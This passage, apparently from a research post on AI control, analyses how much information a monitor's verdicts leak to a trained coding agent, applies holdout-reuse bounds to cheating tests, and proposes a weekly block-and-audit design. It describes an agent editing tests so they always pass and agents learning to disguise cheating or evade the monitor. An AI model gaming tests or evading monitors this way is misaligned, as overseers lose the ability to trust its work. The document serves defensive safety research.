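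### An information budget

The designs differ widely in how much information about the monitor they can pass to the agent. If a developer uses a monitor to choose one of 16 checkpoints, the choice conveys at most 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. Weekly choices would convey at most 52 × 4 = 208 bits over a year.

Flags on single episodes can convey far more. If the monitor flags a share p of episodes, each verdict carries at most

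−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. For p = 1%, this is about 0.081 bits. An agent that works through a million episodes a day, and learns from the verdict on each, could therefore receive up to about 81,000 bits a day. Even if only one verdict in 1,000 leaked, the agent could receive 81 bits a day, and would pass the yearly total for checkpoint choices on the third day.

Such a budget helps a developer decide which leaks to close first. It also shows why a small software error that exposes the monitor's verdicts on individual episodes can matter more than a year of deliberate decisions.

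But a low budget can't prove that a design is safe, because the budget limits information rather than harm. Choosing between two checkpoints takes a single bit, and an earlier example showed that this choice can favour the one that cheats more. As text, 208 bits is 26 characters, just enough for "run the setup script first". Conversely, most of the 81,000 bits might have no effect on the agent, because training is noisy and many flags repeat the same lesson.

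### How often can a developer reuse the same test?

Counting bits does give a guarantee when the purpose is to limit overfitting to a holdout set, which is data that statisticians often set aside to check their conclusions. If they look at the result, change their analysis and check again, they gradually fit the analysis to the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) worked out how to limit this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

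Suppose a developer has a fixed set of test tasks and uses it to estimate how often each new version of an agent cheats. For any version chosen without knowledge of the test results, the chance of a badly misleading estimate is at most β. If earlier results influenced the choice of version, and those results amounted to k bits, the chance is at most

2^k × β

This is because k bits can take at most 2^k values, and each value leads to one version. In the worst case, the overall chance of a misleading estimate is the sum of the chances for each version.

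A larger test set makes β smaller. With n independently chosen tasks, the chance that the measured cheating rate is at least 5 percentage points too low is at most e^(−2n × 0.05²). To keep the overall chance at or below 1%, the developer needs

n = (k × ln 2 + ln 100) / (2 × 0.05²)

test tasks. For the version in use at the end of a year, this gives:

| Use of the test during the year | Bits | Test tasks needed |
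|---|---|---|
| None before the final check | 0 | About 920 |
| Weekly pass or fail, with at most three failures | 14.5 | About 2,900 |
| Weekly pass or fail | 52 | About 8,100 |
| Weekly choice of one of 16 checkpoints | 208 | About 29,800 |

The second case needs so few tasks because a year with at most three failures has only 23,479 possible sequences of results, and log₂ 23,479 is about 14.5. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method uses this idea that the list of results reveals little about the test set if most checks pass. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to replace the test set once the allowed number of failures is reached.

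Another of their methods, Thresholdout, compares an average on the training data with the same average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout average with random noise added. The number of checks the analyst can make grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of checks where the averages aren't close grows no faster than the square of that size.

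These guarantees depend on assumptions that an agent can easily break:

- The test tasks have to be independent samples of the work that matters. If the agent moves from websites to medical software, a guarantee about websites says nothing about its new work.
- The results have to be the only thing that leaks. A developer who reads the transcripts of failed tests learns far more than one bit, and an agent that keeps notes on the test tasks may remember them.
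- The judge has to recognise cheating. If an agent has learned to evade the monitor that judges the tests, its low score will hold up perfectly on new tasks and still be wrong.

The theory therefore protects against overfitting to a set of test tasks, but not against evasion of the monitor. To guard against evasion, the developer needs different evidence, such as hidden tests or human investigation.

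### A weekly design for a coding agent

The following design combines these ideas. It is a proposal and not tested practice, and the numbers are only illustrative.

A company's coding agent works on 100,000 tasks a week for many customers. Its weights stay fixed during the week, and it keeps plain-text notes for each project. An action monitor, which combines a probe with a slower language model, can block the agent's commands. The monitor stores its verdicts where the training software can't read them. A separate audit team has its own tests and monitors, and tells the developers only whether each new version passes.

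On Tuesday, a customer asks the agent to fix a payment program that fails its tests. The agent can't find the bug and tries to edit the tests so that they always pass. The action monitor flags the edit.

1. **Tuesday, block:** The system stops the edit and ends the session with a neutral message. A human engineer takes over the task, so the agent never finds out which other approach would have got past the monitor. The system also undoes the agent's unfinished changes and deletes the notes from that session.
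2. **Tuesday, storage:** The verdict goes into the separate store. The training software sees only that the session is incomplete, as it would after a power failure or a time limit, and it never trains on incomplete sessions.
3. **Wednesday, repair:** An investigator reads the transcript and discovers that the agent has permission to edit test files in many projects. The company makes these files read-only unless a customer asks for new tests. Disguised edits now fail as well as open ones.
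4. **Friday, data:** The training software drops every session from that project for the week, because some of them may contain edits that the monitor missed. Rewards for the other projects come from hidden tests and from whether customers keep the code. Before training starts, an engineer reverses a sample of stored verdicts and checks that the training data stay the same.
5. **Saturday, training:** The developers make a few large updates, with a KL penalty that compares the agent with a thoroughly tested reference version. They replace this reference only twice a year, after a full audit.
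6. **Sunday, audit:** The new version attempts 3,000 secret test tasks, some of which have no honest solution, and the audit team counts the cheating using hidden tests and human checks. The team also runs the action monitor on stored examples of cheating, and recalibrates or refits the probe if necessary.
7. **Monday, release:** If the new version passes, it replaces the old one. If not, the old version stays in use, and the developers look for the cause before they train again. After three failures, the audit team replaces the test tasks.

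The design has drawbacks. If the monitor blocks 500 sessions a week and each investigation takes ten minutes, the investigations take about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. Honest customers will sometimes lose a session to a false alarm, and the agent will learn least from the projects where it has the most trouble.

Even if everything works as planned, training can still teach the agent to evade the monitor in several ways, of which selection is probably the most serious. If the agent disguises its cheating on a project and the monitor never flags it, that episode earns its full reward and enters the training data. Wednesday's repair helps only with loopholes that someone has discovered.

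The pattern of missing sessions can also carry information: about 4,500 bits a week with 500 blocks in 100,000 sessions, compared with one bit for the decision to release. Dropping sessions makes flagged behaviour rarer in the data than disguised behaviour, although it doesn't directly reward the agent for avoiding the monitor.

Customers are a third source of leaks. A customer whose session ended without explanation may write more cautious instructions the next day or complain about unrelated work, and those reactions affect later rewards. The human engineer's finished code also stays in the project, where the agent can read it and work out what happened.

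The company could measure some of these leaks in a simulation before using the design with customers. It would train two copies of the agent on the same tasks for many weekly cycles. The monitor would determine which of the first copy's sessions to block, and the system would block the same number of the second copy's sessions at random. Because the tasks would be artificial, hidden tests could show exactly how often each copy cheated. If disguised cheating became more common in the first copy than in the second, the agent would be learning from the monitor despite the precautions.
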